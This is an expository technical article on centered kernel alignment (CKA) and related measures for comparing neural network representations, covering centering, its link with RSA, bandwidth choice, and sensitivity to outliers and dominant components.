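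Yves Escoufier's RV coefficient avoids this problem by turning each table into a Gram matrix before taking the cosine. Robert and Escoufier (1976), in *A Unifying Tool for Linear Multivariate Statistical Methods*, treat two sets of measurements on the same n individuals as two configurations of n points, and use the coefficient to measure how similar the configurations are. The two layers in the swapping example have an RV coefficient of 1. For two single neurons, the RV coefficient is the square of their correlation, so a correlation of 0.3 or −0.3 gives 0.09.

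Linear CKA is the RV coefficient, as Kornblith and colleagues acknowledge. They also equate it with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is right if we apply Tucker's formula to the Gram matrices. Abdi points out that the two coefficients agree only for Gram matrices.

Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues came to the same cosine while looking for a way to choose kernels, and introduced it as kernel alignment in *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (2001). For a task with two classes, they label each example +1 or −1 and collect the labels in a vector y. The ideal Gram matrix is then yyᵀ, which has +1 for every pair in the same class and −1 for every other pair. The cosine between K and yyᵀ indicates how well a kernel suits the task before anyone trains a classifier. They did not center the matrices. They noticed that the diagonal, where each example is compared with itself, biases the value for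 finite samples, but they kept the diagonal for simplicity and judged the effect "not significant". That is reasonable for their purpose, but the bias can be large when a layer has more neurons than there are examples.

In 2012, Cortes and colleagues added the centering step. They also reported errors in the earlier proofs that a highly aligned kernel allows accurate classification, and proved a corresponding result for the centered version. Kornblith and colleagues then replaced the label matrix with the Gram matrix of a second layer. Someone choosing a kernel can check whether high alignment goes with high accuracy, but someone comparing two layers has no independent measure of their similarity to check the score against.

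### What centering removes

Take two layers of one neuron each. Both neurons have a mean activation of 10, and their fluctuations around it have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. Four examples are enough to show this: x = (11, 11, 9, 9) and y = (11, 9, 11, 9). The dot product of x and y is 400, and the dot product of each with itself is 404. For one-neuron layers, the uncentered alignment is the square of the cosine between the two columns:

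(400/404)² = (100/101)² ≈ 0.98.

After we subtract the means, the columns become (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). Their dot product is 0, so CKA is 0. The shared offset of 10 accounts for almost all of the uncentered score. Many layers have such offsets. For example, the output of a ReLU neuron is never negative.

Skipping the centering step can also make the score too low. Cortes and colleagues place a fraction α of the examples at the point (−1, 0) with label −1, and the rest at (1, 0) with label +1. Their kernel is the dot product plus 1. It equals 2 for two examples at the same point and 0 for two at different points, so it separates the classes perfectly. But its uncentered alignment with the labels is √(α² + (1 − α)²), which is only 0.71 when the classes are equal in size. The centered alignment is 1 for any mixture of the two classes.

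They then tested both versions on real data. For each of five prediction tasks, they computed the alignment of a range of kernels with the target and correlated it with the accuracy each kernel achieved:

| Task | Centered | Uncentered |
|---|---|---|
| Kinematics | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Ionosphere | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| German | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Spambase | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Splice | 0.95 | −0.45 |

Centering made little difference on three of the tasks, but on the splice task the uncentered score tended to be higher for the worse kernels. So a user can't tell in advance whether the uncentered score will work.

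Cortes and colleagues stress that centering has to happen in feature space, which means removing the mean of every row and column of the Gram matrix. Subtracting only the overall mean from every entry, as one would for an ordinary correlation, is not enough. Suppose that the fluctuations of the two neurons with mean 10 have a correlation of −0.5. CKA is then 0.25. If we subtract only the overall mean from each Gram matrix and correlate the entries, the population value is about −0.50, because each entry still contains ten times the fluctuation of each of its two examples, and these terms outweigh the product of the fluctuations.

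### The link with representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists who use representational similarity analysis (RSA) usually compute a distance between the responses to each pair of stimuli, then compare the table of distances from one brain or model with the table from another. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) gives conditions under which this comparison produces exactly the CKA score.

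First, the distances must come from the kernel through

D_ij = K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij.

With a linear kernel, entry (i, j) of each distance table D is the squared Euclidean distance between the responses to examples i and j. We must then center each table by replacing D with HDH, and compare the centered tables by their cosine.

Centering removes terms that are constant along each row, such as K_ii, or down each column, such as K_jj, so HDH = −2HKH. The factor of −2 appears in both tables, so it cancels in the cosine.

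The result also covers nonlinear kernels. An RBF kernel gives D_ij = 2 − 2k(x_i, x_j), which grows with distance but levels off at 2. Williams connects this with topological RSA, a recent variant that flattens large distances. Unsquared distances correspond to the distance kernel of Sejdinovic and colleagues, so centered RSA on them equals CKA with that kernel and generally differs from linear CKA.

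If the conditions don't hold, the scores can disagree badly. For x = (−1, 0, 1) and y = x², the squared distances between the three pairs of inputs are 1, 1 and 4 in x, and 1, 1 and 0 in y. Linear CKA is 0, and the cosine between the uncentered distance tables is 1/3. Spearman's rank correlation, the traditional choice in RSA, is −1, because the pair farthest apart in x is closest in y.

All three scores are valid, but they have different scales. Williams notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane can bring the uncentered cosine below 1/3. Centering restores a range that starts at 0, though Williams leaves open whether it is always desirable. When the conditions hold, results carry over from one method to the other. For example, the error bounds of Cortes and colleagues apply to centered RSA. But we can't compare a published RSA score with a published CKA score until we know how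 each was centered and which comparison each paper used.

### From a similarity to a distance

Some analyses need a distance between networks. Using 1 − CKA for this gives a measure that is symmetric and is zero only when the centered Gram matrices are proportional. But it violates the triangle inequality, so the direct distance between two points can be longer than a route through a third.

Suppose one layer separates only the animals from the truck, another separates only the cat from the dog, and a third makes both distinctions with equal variance. The first two layers have a CKA of 0, so the distance between them is 1. Each has a CKA of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with the third layer, so their distances to the third layer add up to only 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.58.

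Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, repair this by taking the arccosine:

d(K, L) = arccos(CKA(K, L)).

This is the angle itself, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees for the standard score. In the example, the two steps are 45 degrees each and the direct distance is 90 degrees, so the inequality holds with both sides equal.

To prove it in general, let A, B and C be three centered Gram matrices divided by their norms. Let a be the angle between A and B, and c the angle between B and C. We can split A and C into a part along B and a part perpendicular to it:

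A = B cos a + U sin a,  C = B cos c + V sin c,

where U and V have norm 1 and are perpendicular to B. Then

⟨A, C⟩ = cos a cos c + ⟨U, V⟩ sin a sin c ≥ cos a cos c − sin a sin c = cos(a + c).

The inequality holds because ⟨U, V⟩ is at least −1. Cosine decreases from 0 to 180 degrees, so the angle between A and C is at most a + c.

The correction matters most when many networks are similar, because the cosine barely changes at small angles. If three layers lie along an arc at intervals of 10 degrees, 1 − CKA is 0.015 for each neighbouring pair but 0.060 for the two ends, which is twice the sum of the two neighbouring values.

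Williams and colleagues looked for violations of the triangle inequality in two other measures. A distance based on canonical correlation, without the arccosine, violated it for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and for about 10% of 100,000 pairs of image networks. RSA with rank correlation violated it for 14 of the 1,128 pairs of brain regions. When they grouped the brain regions into trees by similarity, the trees built with and without the arccosine were only about 85% alike.

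Taking the arccosine of CKA doesn't change which of two pairs of layers is more similar, so a study that only ranks pairs can use CKA directly. The angle is better for clustering networks, finding their nearest neighbours or placing them on a map, because methods for these tasks often rely on the triangle inequality.

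## The linear kernel: what raises and lowers the score

Most CKA studies use the linear kernel. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) knew of only two papers that had compared neural networks using a different kernel. We can rewrite linear CKA as a sum over the principal components of the two layers, which shows what raises and lowers the score.

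### Computing it from examples or from neurons

As the previous section showed, linear CKA has two equal forms for centered activations:

CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The example form on the left uses n-by-n matrices, while the feature form on the right uses matrices whose sides are the layer widths, p and q. If both layers have width p, computing the two Gram matrices takes about 2n²p multiplications and computing the three feature matrices takes about 3np², so the feature form needs fewer multiplications once n exceeds about 1.5p.

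Kornblith and colleagues compared the layers of translation models on 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each Gram matrix would have had 5.7 billion entries, while the size of the feature matrices doesn't depend on the number of tokens. For convolutional image networks, the example form often has smaller matrices. A layer with 96 channels at each of 32 × 32 positions has 98,304 neurons, so XᵀX has 9.7 billion entries, while the Gram matrix for 10,000 images has 100 million.

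### The sum over principal components

Write each centered Gram matrix in terms of its eigenvalues and its eigenvectors of length 1:

K = Σᵢ λᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ,  L = Σⱼ ηⱼ bⱼbⱼᵀ.

The aᵢ and bⱼ are the two layers' principal components, and λᵢ and ηⱼ are proportional to their variances. The inner product of aᵢaᵢᵀ and bⱼbⱼᵀ is tr(aᵢaᵢᵀbⱼbⱼᵀ) = ⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩². Within one matrix the eigenvectors are perpendicular, so ‖K‖² = Σλᵢ². Therefore

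CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ ηⱼ ⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩² / (√(Σλᵢ²) √(Σηⱼ²)).

The patterns are centered and have length 1, so ⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩² is the squared correlation between two components, one from each layer. The score is a weighted sum of these squared correlations over all such pairs, with each weight proportional to the product of the two components' variances.

In the photograph example, the first layer's eigenvalues are 6 (animals against truck) and 2 (cat against dog). The second layer has only one pattern, with eigenvalue 14. Its squared correlations with the first layer's patterns are 81/84 and 1/28, so the numerator is 14 × 6 × 81/84 + 14 × 2 × 1/28 = 81 + 1 = 82. The distinction between cat and dog accounts for a quarter of the first layer's variance but only 1/82 of the numerator.

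When we compare a layer with itself, each component contributes λᵢ² to ‖K‖². A component with a tenth of another's standard deviation has a hundredth of its variance, so it contributes a ten-thousandth as much. We can calculate a component's share of ‖K‖² from the layer's effective dimensionality, the participation ratio D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². D equals k when k components share the variance equally and is close to 1 when one component has nearly all of it. A component with a fraction f of the variance contributes a fraction f²D of ‖K‖².

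Suppose half of a layer's variance lies in one component and 100 others share the rest equally. Then D is 3.96, and the large component accounts for 0.25 × 3.96 = 99% of ‖K‖². Two such layers score 0.99 if they share the large component, even if none of their other components correlate between the layers.

### Canonical correlation and regression

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the neurons in one layer and a weighted sum of the neurons in the other that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The average of the squared correlations is a common summary. Linear regression instead predicts each neuron in X from a weighted sum of the neurons in Y, and its score is the fraction of X's total variance that the predictions explain. Kornblith and colleagues show that both use the same squared overlaps as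 linear CKA but weight them differently (here X has p independent neurons, and Y has at least as many):

| Measure | Weight on ⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩² | Sum divided by |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 1 | p |
| Regression of X on Y | λᵢ | Σλᵢ |
| Linear CKA | λᵢηⱼ | √(Σλᵢ²) √(Ση ⱼ²) |

Replacing every eigenvalue λ with λ/(λ + κ) before computing CKA creates a continuous path between CCA and linear CKA. At κ = 0 all the weights are 1, which gives CCA for layers of equal width. As κ grows, the weights become proportional to λ and the score approaches linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues advise against intermediate values of κ for exploratory work, partly because the choice of κ makes it less clear what "similarity" means.

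Two small cases show how far the measures can diverge. Let u, v and w be centered patterns across the examples, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. The matrix [10u, v] represents a layer of two neurons, one with ten times the standard deviation of the other.

- **The same patterns at different scales.** Let X = [10u, v] and Y = [u, 10v]. The eigenvalues for u and v are 100 and 1 in X, and 1 and 100 in Y. The numerator of CKA is 100 × 1 + 1 × 100 = 200 and the denominator is 100² + 1² = 10,001, so CKA is about 0.02. Either layer is an invertible linear map of the other, so CCA and regression both give 1.
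- **One shared pattern out of two.** Let X = [10u, v] and Y = [10u, w]. Only u overlaps, and CKA is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. Regression gives 100/101, about 0.99. CCA gives 0.5.

All of these values describe the geometry correctly. In the first example, inputs that are far apart in X can be close together in Y. In the second, the distances between inputs are almost the same in both layers. But a following layer could multiply v by ten, and if the task depends on v, X is useful and Y is not. Davari and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt in which removing a layer's low-variance components hardly affected CKA, even when classifiers trained on the layer became significantly less accurate.

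There is also a case for giving the small components little weight. Kornblith and colleagues trained two networks from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They checked how each network's Gram matrix acted on the other's eigenvectors. The two agreed mainly on the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. In a layer of 64 neurons near the output, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. CCA gives the other 54 dimensions the same weight as these ten. Linear CKA concentrates on the dimensions that training reproduces from different random starts, but it misses any small component that matters.

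### Blocks of similar layers

The effect of the weighting is easiest to see when one component dominates. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, studied residual networks (ResNets), image classifiers in which groups of layers add their output to their input. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with depths from 14 to 164 and widths up to ten times the standard, using ten random starts for each design. They used a batch estimator to compute linear CKA between every pair of layers in each network and plotted the scores as a heatmap.

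In small networks, similarity between layers followed a checkerboard pattern that reflects the architecture. In wide or deep networks, many consecutive later layers had very high CKA with one another, which appeared as a large square. Nguyen and colleagues called this the block structure. It also appeared in narrower networks when they were trained on less data, so it depends on a network's size relative to its training data.

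In each layer inside the block, the first principal component explained most of the variance. When this is true of both layers being compared, one term dominates the double sum, and CKA is close to ⟨a₁, b₁⟩², the squared correlation between the two first components. A heatmap of this squared correlation showed a similar block. After Nguyen and colleagues removed the first component from every layer and recomputed CKA, the block almost disappeared. In networks without a block, the first component explained much less of the variance, and its similarity across layers did not resemble the CKA heatmap.

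High CKA was still informative about function. Linear classifiers trained on each layer's activations became steadily more accurate with depth in networks without a block, but barely improved inside a block. Deleting groups of layers from the middle stage of a network with a block also reduced accuracy only slightly. So the layers in the block did little to make the classes easier to separate, although each one still transformed its input nonlinearly.

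The pattern reversed between networks trained from different random starts. Layers outside the block were fairly similar, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar. This was puzzling because a component that explains most of the variance and persists through many layers seems to reflect something important about the data, so one would expect other networks to find it too.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the component to a small group of images. They projected every image's activations onto the first component. Most projections were small, but those of a few "dominant" images were orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one network the dominant images all had blue backgrounds, and in another network of the same design they had white ones. Nguyen and colleagues made solid-colour images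 by copying the top left pixel of a dominant image across the frame. These activated the layers even more strongly than the originals. Solid white images had little effect on the network that responded to blue.

Removing the most dominant 10% of images from the evaluation eliminated the block in all three deep networks tested, and removing 1% was enough in one of them.

Such examples can be less extreme when more of them lie in the same direction. For 10,000 examples at a typical distance of 1 from the mean, with an effective dimensionality of 16, the squared norm of the Gram matrix is 10,000²/16, or 2,500². A group of m outliers, all at distance c in the same direction, adds a component with an eigenvalue of about mc². This component supplies half of the new squared norm when mc² = 2,500. A single outlier must therefore lie 50 times as far from the mean as a typical example, but 100 outliers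 in the same direction need to lie only five times as far.

The same calculation explains the low scores between networks. Dominant examples raise CKA if two layers share them and lower it otherwise. Suppose 1% of the images dominate one network and a different 1% dominate another. The patterns that pick out the two groups have a correlation of about −0.01, so ⟨a₁, b₁⟩² is 0.0001 and CKA is close to zero, however well the networks agree on the other 98% of the images.

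The block is not necessary for good performance. Nguyen and colleagues eliminated it by adding a penalty to training whenever the first component explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed about the same (94.3% without the penalty and 94.4% with it, for a network of depth 110), and on the harder CIFAR-100 it rose slightly, for example from 74.1% to 75.1%. Networks trained with the penalty were also more similar across random starts. Two standard networks may therefore have a low CKA because different background colours activate them most strongly, a difference that has almost no effect on accuracy.

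### Moving some of the examples

Davari and colleagues turned the effect of outliers into a theorem. Start with a layer X and make a copy Y. In the copy, leave a fraction ρ of the examples where they are and move all the others a distance c in a single direction. As c grows, the difference between the moved and the unmoved examples becomes the only component of Y that matters. Let t be the centered pattern that separates the two groups. CKA then approaches

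tᵀKt / (‖t‖² ‖K‖).

Let m be the mean activation of the unmoved examples in X, and let s be the average squared length of all the activations in X. The activations sum to zero, so the moved examples add up to −nρm, which gives tᵀKt = ‖Xᵀt‖² = n²ρ²‖m‖². We also have ‖t‖² = nρ(1 − ρ) and ‖K‖ = ns/√D. Putting these together gives the theorem:

CKA → [ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [‖m‖²/s] × √D.

The limit does not depend on the direction of the move or on what the examples mean. If D is 16 and only one of 10,000 examples moves, starting from a typical length, CKA falls towards 0.0004, even though the other 9,999 examples keep the same positions relative to one another.

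Davari and colleagues tested this on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and another 10,000 from an identical cube shifted by 1.1 along the first axis, so that a flat boundary separates the two sets. They then moved the second cube in a random direction. CKA between the original and the altered data quickly fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. An RBF score also fell, except at the smallest bandwidth they tried.

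For a more realistic test, they took the activations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in the last hidden layer of a trained network. They fitted a linear classifier and moved the activations of one class at a time in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA fell towards 0, yet a single linear classifier still sorted both the original and the altered activations with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the activations of a single image also lowered the score, but they had to be moved much farther.

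These experiments edit a table of activations. Davari and colleagues changed an actual network by training a CIFAR-10 classifier further, so that it kept its original outputs but produced a CKA heatmap of their choice. The network began with 85.9% accuracy. They raised the similarity between all its layers in one run, which ended at 85.5% accuracy, and lowered it in another, which ended at 85.4%. Other runs produced heatmaps in the shape of a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, all with accuracy above 85%. They also removed the block structure from wide ResNets, whose accuracy changed by about half a percentage point. When they plotted the activations of one altered network, part of a single class had moved away from everything else, although the training goals did not specify that change.

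### Whether the score should change

A measure of geometry should change when the geometry changes. In the two-cube example, before the move, two points in the same cube are about 12.9 apart on average and two points in different cubes about 13.0, so the distances barely reveal that there are two groups. After a move of 50, points in different cubes are about 52 apart, and the single diffuse cloud has become two distant clusters. A score for how a layer arranges its inputs should fall sharply here, even though the same boundary still separates the groups.

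Kornblith and colleagues had also argued that such distances are meaningful, because techniques that apply a painting's style to a photograph already use them successfully.

This reply justifies the definition of CKA, but not the inference from a low score to a difference in function, which the retrained networks refute. The reply is also weaker when a single outlier, such as one image in 10,000, determines the score. The score then reflects almost nothing about how the other images are arranged, but most readers of a heatmap would assume that it describes them all. Nguyen's dominant images show that ordinary training can produce a milder version of this problem.

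Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter the transformations they studied. They are most concerned about models whose training the researcher doesn't know or control, and they recommend using several measures together.

It is not obvious how to resolve part of the disagreement without an independent measure of similarity. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, point out that tests like Davari's rely on changes whose importance has been argued for rather than observed. They looked for an independent standard in the acoustics of vowels, whose arrangement phoneticians can measure without a neural network. Using representational similarity analysis, they compared speech models and simple sound features with this arrangement in fifteen languages. The gap between the models and the simple features was 0.0545, but changing which vowel categories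 were included moved it by 0.146 on average. This result concerns a method related to CKA, not CKA itself, but it is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' finding, from removing a few images, that the choice of inputs can matter more than the difference under study.

Another option is to use only the order of the distances. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) take three examples at a time and check whether the first is closer to the second than to the third. Their score is the fraction of triplets on which two layers agree, and unrelated layers score about ½. Moving 1% of the examples affects only about 3% of the triplets, so it can change the score by at most about 0.03, however far those examples move. But the score doesn't measure how much closer one example is than another.

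### Very large activations in language models

Language models also have dominant examples. At each layer, a model computes one activation vector per token. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the first token of a text has extremely large activations in the intermediate layers of nearly every model tested, whatever the token is. Full stops and line breaks can have them too. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the activation vectors of two such tokens differ in direction by only 3.1 degrees on average. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, once these activations appear, their size and direction stay almost constant through the middle layers and across inputs.

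These tokens resemble the dominant images in ResNets because their activations are large and point in the same direction, and because they are the same examples in every layer. If a study treats each token as one example, the sum over principal components predicts a CKA close to 1 between the middle layers, whatever happens to the remaining tokens. This is a prediction, not a measured score. In texts of 100 tokens, the first tokens make up 1% of the examples. In the calculation above, that share of outliers supplied half of the squared norm when they were only five times the typical distance from the mean.

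Other studies average activations over all the tokens in a text and treat each text as one example. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in an early phase of the work, this approach gave almost any two words a cosine similarity of about 1.000, even words picked at random, because a single early token dominated the average. The researchers therefore left out the first position before computing CKA and their other scores.

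An offset that is the same for every text affects raw cosine similarity more than CKA, because centering removes it. But averaging over tokens divides the first token's activations by the number of tokens, so the offset they add is smaller in longer texts. If the lengths vary, centering leaves a component that depends on text length. Two models could then have a high CKA partly because the activations of both vary with text length.

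A few unusual neurons do not always dominate. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured the variance of individual neurons over a sample of 2,048 tokens. On average, the highest-variance neuron accounted for about 9% of the total variance (1% to 17% across models), and the top five together for about 19%. If the effective dimensionality is 20, a component with 9% of the variance contributes 16% of ‖K‖², while one with 17% contributes 58%. The leading principal component has at least as much variance as any single neuron, so these figures are lower limits on its contribution.

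The emphasis on large components is useful in some applications. A language model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for the tokens it has processed, and these take up a lot of memory. *xKV* (2025) compresses them by using dominant components that several layers share. Layers with high CKA are suitable for this, even when the vectors for individual tokens have little cosine similarity from one layer to the next.

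Researchers comparing whole representations can check how much a result depends on the largest components by removing them. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) studies 25 small language models, trained on five kinds of text with five random starts each. It compares the models with one another using linear CKA and reports the participation ratio, which measures how many directions carry substantial variance. It also compares the models with brain recordings using representational similarity analysis, and repeats that analysis without the leading principal components to see whether the result depends on a few dominant directions.

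## The RBF kernel and its bandwidth

Dot products have no upper limit, so a few examples with very large activations can decide a linear CKA score. The RBF kernel replaces the dot product with a similarity that depends only on the distance between two examples and never leaves the range from 0 to 1:

K_ij = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2σ²)).

RBF CKA computes this matrix for each layer, centers both matrices and takes their cosine. The kernel has infinitely many features, so we can't reduce the computation by rewriting it in terms of neurons, and we always need the n-by-n matrices. We also have to choose the bandwidth σ.

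### The median rule

Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction c of the median distance between examples, computed separately for each layer. Two examples at the median distance then have a similarity of exp(−1/(2c²)). This is 0.61 for c = 1, 0.46 for c = 0.8, 0.04 for c = 0.4 and 0.000004 for c = 0.2, so a modest change in c can determine whether a typical pair counts as similar.

If σ were fixed, the score would depend on the scale of the activations. The kernel depends only on the ratio of distance to σ, so multiplying every activation by 5 has the same effect as dividing σ by 5. Setting σ in proportion to the median distance keeps the ratio and the score the same, because the median distance scales with the activations.

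*Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) compares embeddings of different kinds of data with a single bandwidth, taken from the distances in both sets together, rather than a separate median for each set. This works if the two sets have distances of similar size. Suppose the distances are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 in one layer and ten times as large in the other. The pooled median is 6.5, which is 4.3 times the first layer's median and 0.43 times the second's. With σ set to 6.5, all pairs in the first layer have similarities between about 0.90 and 0.99, while half of the pairs in the second have similarities below 0.01. Rescaling either layer would also change the score.

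### Narrow bandwidths

As σ approaches 0, the similarity of any two distinct points approaches 0, but each example keeps a similarity of 1 with itself. Both Gram matrices therefore approach the identity matrix I. Centering turns I into HIH = H, so

CKA → ⟨H, H⟩ / (‖H‖ ‖H‖) = 1,

whatever the two layers compute. (If a layer sends several inputs to the same point, their similarity stays at 1 and the limit can be lower.)

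Four inputs are enough to see this happen. One single-neuron layer responds to them with 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another responds with 2, 4, 1 and 3. The responses are uncorrelated, so linear CKA is 0. No two inputs that are next to each other in the first layer are next to each other in the second. The median distance is 1.5 in both layers, and RBF CKA depends on c as follows:

| c | RBF CKA |
|---|---|
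| 2 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 |

At c = 0.2 the layers get a perfect score, although no pair of inputs that is close in one layer is close in the other. The score comes entirely from pairing each input with itself, which also causes the upward bias in the standard estimate. In a larger dataset some pairs are much closer than the median distance, so c usually has to be smaller for the score to get this close to 1.

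Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) observed this limit in real networks in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images, using 204 pairs of models and four bandwidths. At the smallest bandwidth, σ = 0.1, the scores were close to 1, but most pairs of models did not score significantly lower when the examples were shuffled so that captions no longer matched images. At bandwidths of 0.5, 2 and 5, the correctly matched data scored above chance.

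Gröger and colleagues conclude that the models agree on which examples are near each other but not on how near they are. The result at σ = 0.1 is weak evidence that the models disagree about distances, because a Gram matrix that close to the identity holds almost no information about any distances except the very smallest.

### Wide bandwidths

For large σ we can expand the exponential as exp(−u) = 1 − u + u²/2 − …, with u equal to the squared distance divided by 2σ². Let D be the matrix of squared distances. Then

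K = 11ᵀ − D/(2σ²) + terms of order 1/σ⁴.

Centering removes the matrix of ones. It also turns D into −2 times the centered linear Gram matrix, the same step that links CKA to representational similarity analysis. This leaves

HKH = HXXᵀH/σ² + terms of order 1/σ⁴.

The factor 1/σ² cancels in the cosine, so RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth σ grows. The difference between them shrinks in proportion to 1/σ², so doubling a large bandwidth cuts it to about a quarter.

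*Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* (Alvarez, 2022) proves this result, including the case in which only one of the two layers has an RBF kernel. The proof depends on centering. Without centering, both Gram matrices would approach the matrix of ones, and the score for any two layers would approach 1. In Alvarez's example, one layer places two inputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other places them at (1, 0) and (1, 1). The uncentered RBF score is 1 at every bandwidth, but the uncentered linear score is 3/√14, or about 0.80.

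The required bandwidth depends on the largest distances, because the expansion is least accurate for them. Alvarez defines the eccentricity ρ of a layer's activations as the largest distance divided by the median distance, and uses the larger of the two layers' values. If c is at least ρ/2, the difference between RBF and linear CKA is at most a constant times (ρ/c)². The constant is the same for all layers, but Alvarez does not give its value, so the theorem doesn't determine the bandwidth at which the difference becomes negligible.

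Alvarez trained small fully connected networks on twelve datasets, with 50 training runs for each dataset and architecture, and used linear and RBF CKA to compare the first hidden layer with the last. The RBF bandwidth was c times the median distance, with c ranging from 1/16 to 256. At large bandwidths, the difference between the two scores fell as 1/c² on every dataset. The 1/c² decline tended to begin at a larger c when ρ was larger (the correlation was 0.85), and once c exceeded ρ, the scores differed by about 1% or less.

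The eccentricity ρ ranged from about 1.9 to 25. The highest values came from a dataset with eight unusual examples, which moved farther from the rest as the networks grew wider. In high dimensions, distances between ordinary points tend to become more equal, which pushes ρ towards 1. An RBF kernel on a wide layer may therefore behave almost linearly at moderate bandwidths, unless the layer has outliers.

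Alvarez recommends choosing c below ρ to capture nonlinear structure. The kernels can differ only in that range, but a bandwidth inside it doesn't guarantee that they will. On a diabetes dataset, ρ was 4.8, yet RBF and linear CKA were nearly equal over most of the range. Linear CKA was close to 1 on this dataset, so the two layers had almost proportional distances, and the median rule then gives them almost the same RBF matrix.

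The difference also does not change steadily with c. In the widest networks trained on a set of DNA sequences, the average difference was 77% of the linear score when the bandwidth was a quarter of the median distance, 4% at an eighth and 18% at a sixteenth. At the median distance or above, the two kernels' scores differed by less than 10% in all the networks with two hidden layers. But in networks with three hidden layers, trained on tic-tac-toe positions, they differed by 44% at the median.

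### Finding the corresponding layer

Kornblith and colleagues devised a test with a known answer. They trained ten copies of a 10-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random initializations. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and counted the match as correct if both layers were in the same position. They left out the output layer, so a random guess among the other nine would be right 11% of the time.

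They repeated the test with ten Transformer encoders, the half of a translation model that reads the source text. Each encoder had 12 sublayers. A sublayer normalises its input, rescales each channel, applies either attention or a small feed-forward network, and adds the result to the original input. Kornblith and colleagues ran the test on the activations after each of these four steps. The table gives the percentage of correct matches:

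| Measure | Convolutional | Normalised | Rescaled | Attention or feed-forward | After addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
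| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, c = 0.2 | 80.6 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| RBF CKA, c = 0.4 | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| RBF CKA, c = 0.8 | 99.3 | 80.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 90.0 |

(Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of a layer's activations.)

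In the convolutional networks, CKA far outperformed the other measures. The linear kernel and the two wider RBF kernels were all almost perfect, so the test could not show which of them was best. The RBF kernel with c = 0.2 did worse, as expected from the narrow-bandwidth limit. As every score moves towards 1, small differences between close pairs decide which layer scores highest.

On the Transformers, which were harder, RBF CKA with c = 0.4 or 0.8 beat linear CKA after each of the four steps. The margin was less than one point after rescaling but 24.5 points after the addition (98.1% against 73.6%, with c = 0.4). Kornblith and colleagues use the linear kernel by default and report that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, but their Transformer results are an exception.

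They don't explain the gap. Outliers are one possible cause, because the RBF kernel limits their influence. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 examples are outliers, all far away in the same direction. Under a linear kernel, their eigenvalue grows without limit as they move farther away. In the RBF feature space, every example has length 1 and no two have a negative dot product, so the squared distance between the outliers' mean and the mean of the rest is at most 2. The component that separates the groups then has size at most about 2 × 100 = 200, however far away the outliers are. If the other examples have an effective dimensionality of 16 and c = 1, their centered Gram matrix has a norm of roughly 760, so the outliers add at most about 7% to its square. The outliers also hardly affect the median distance, since only 2% of pairs include one.

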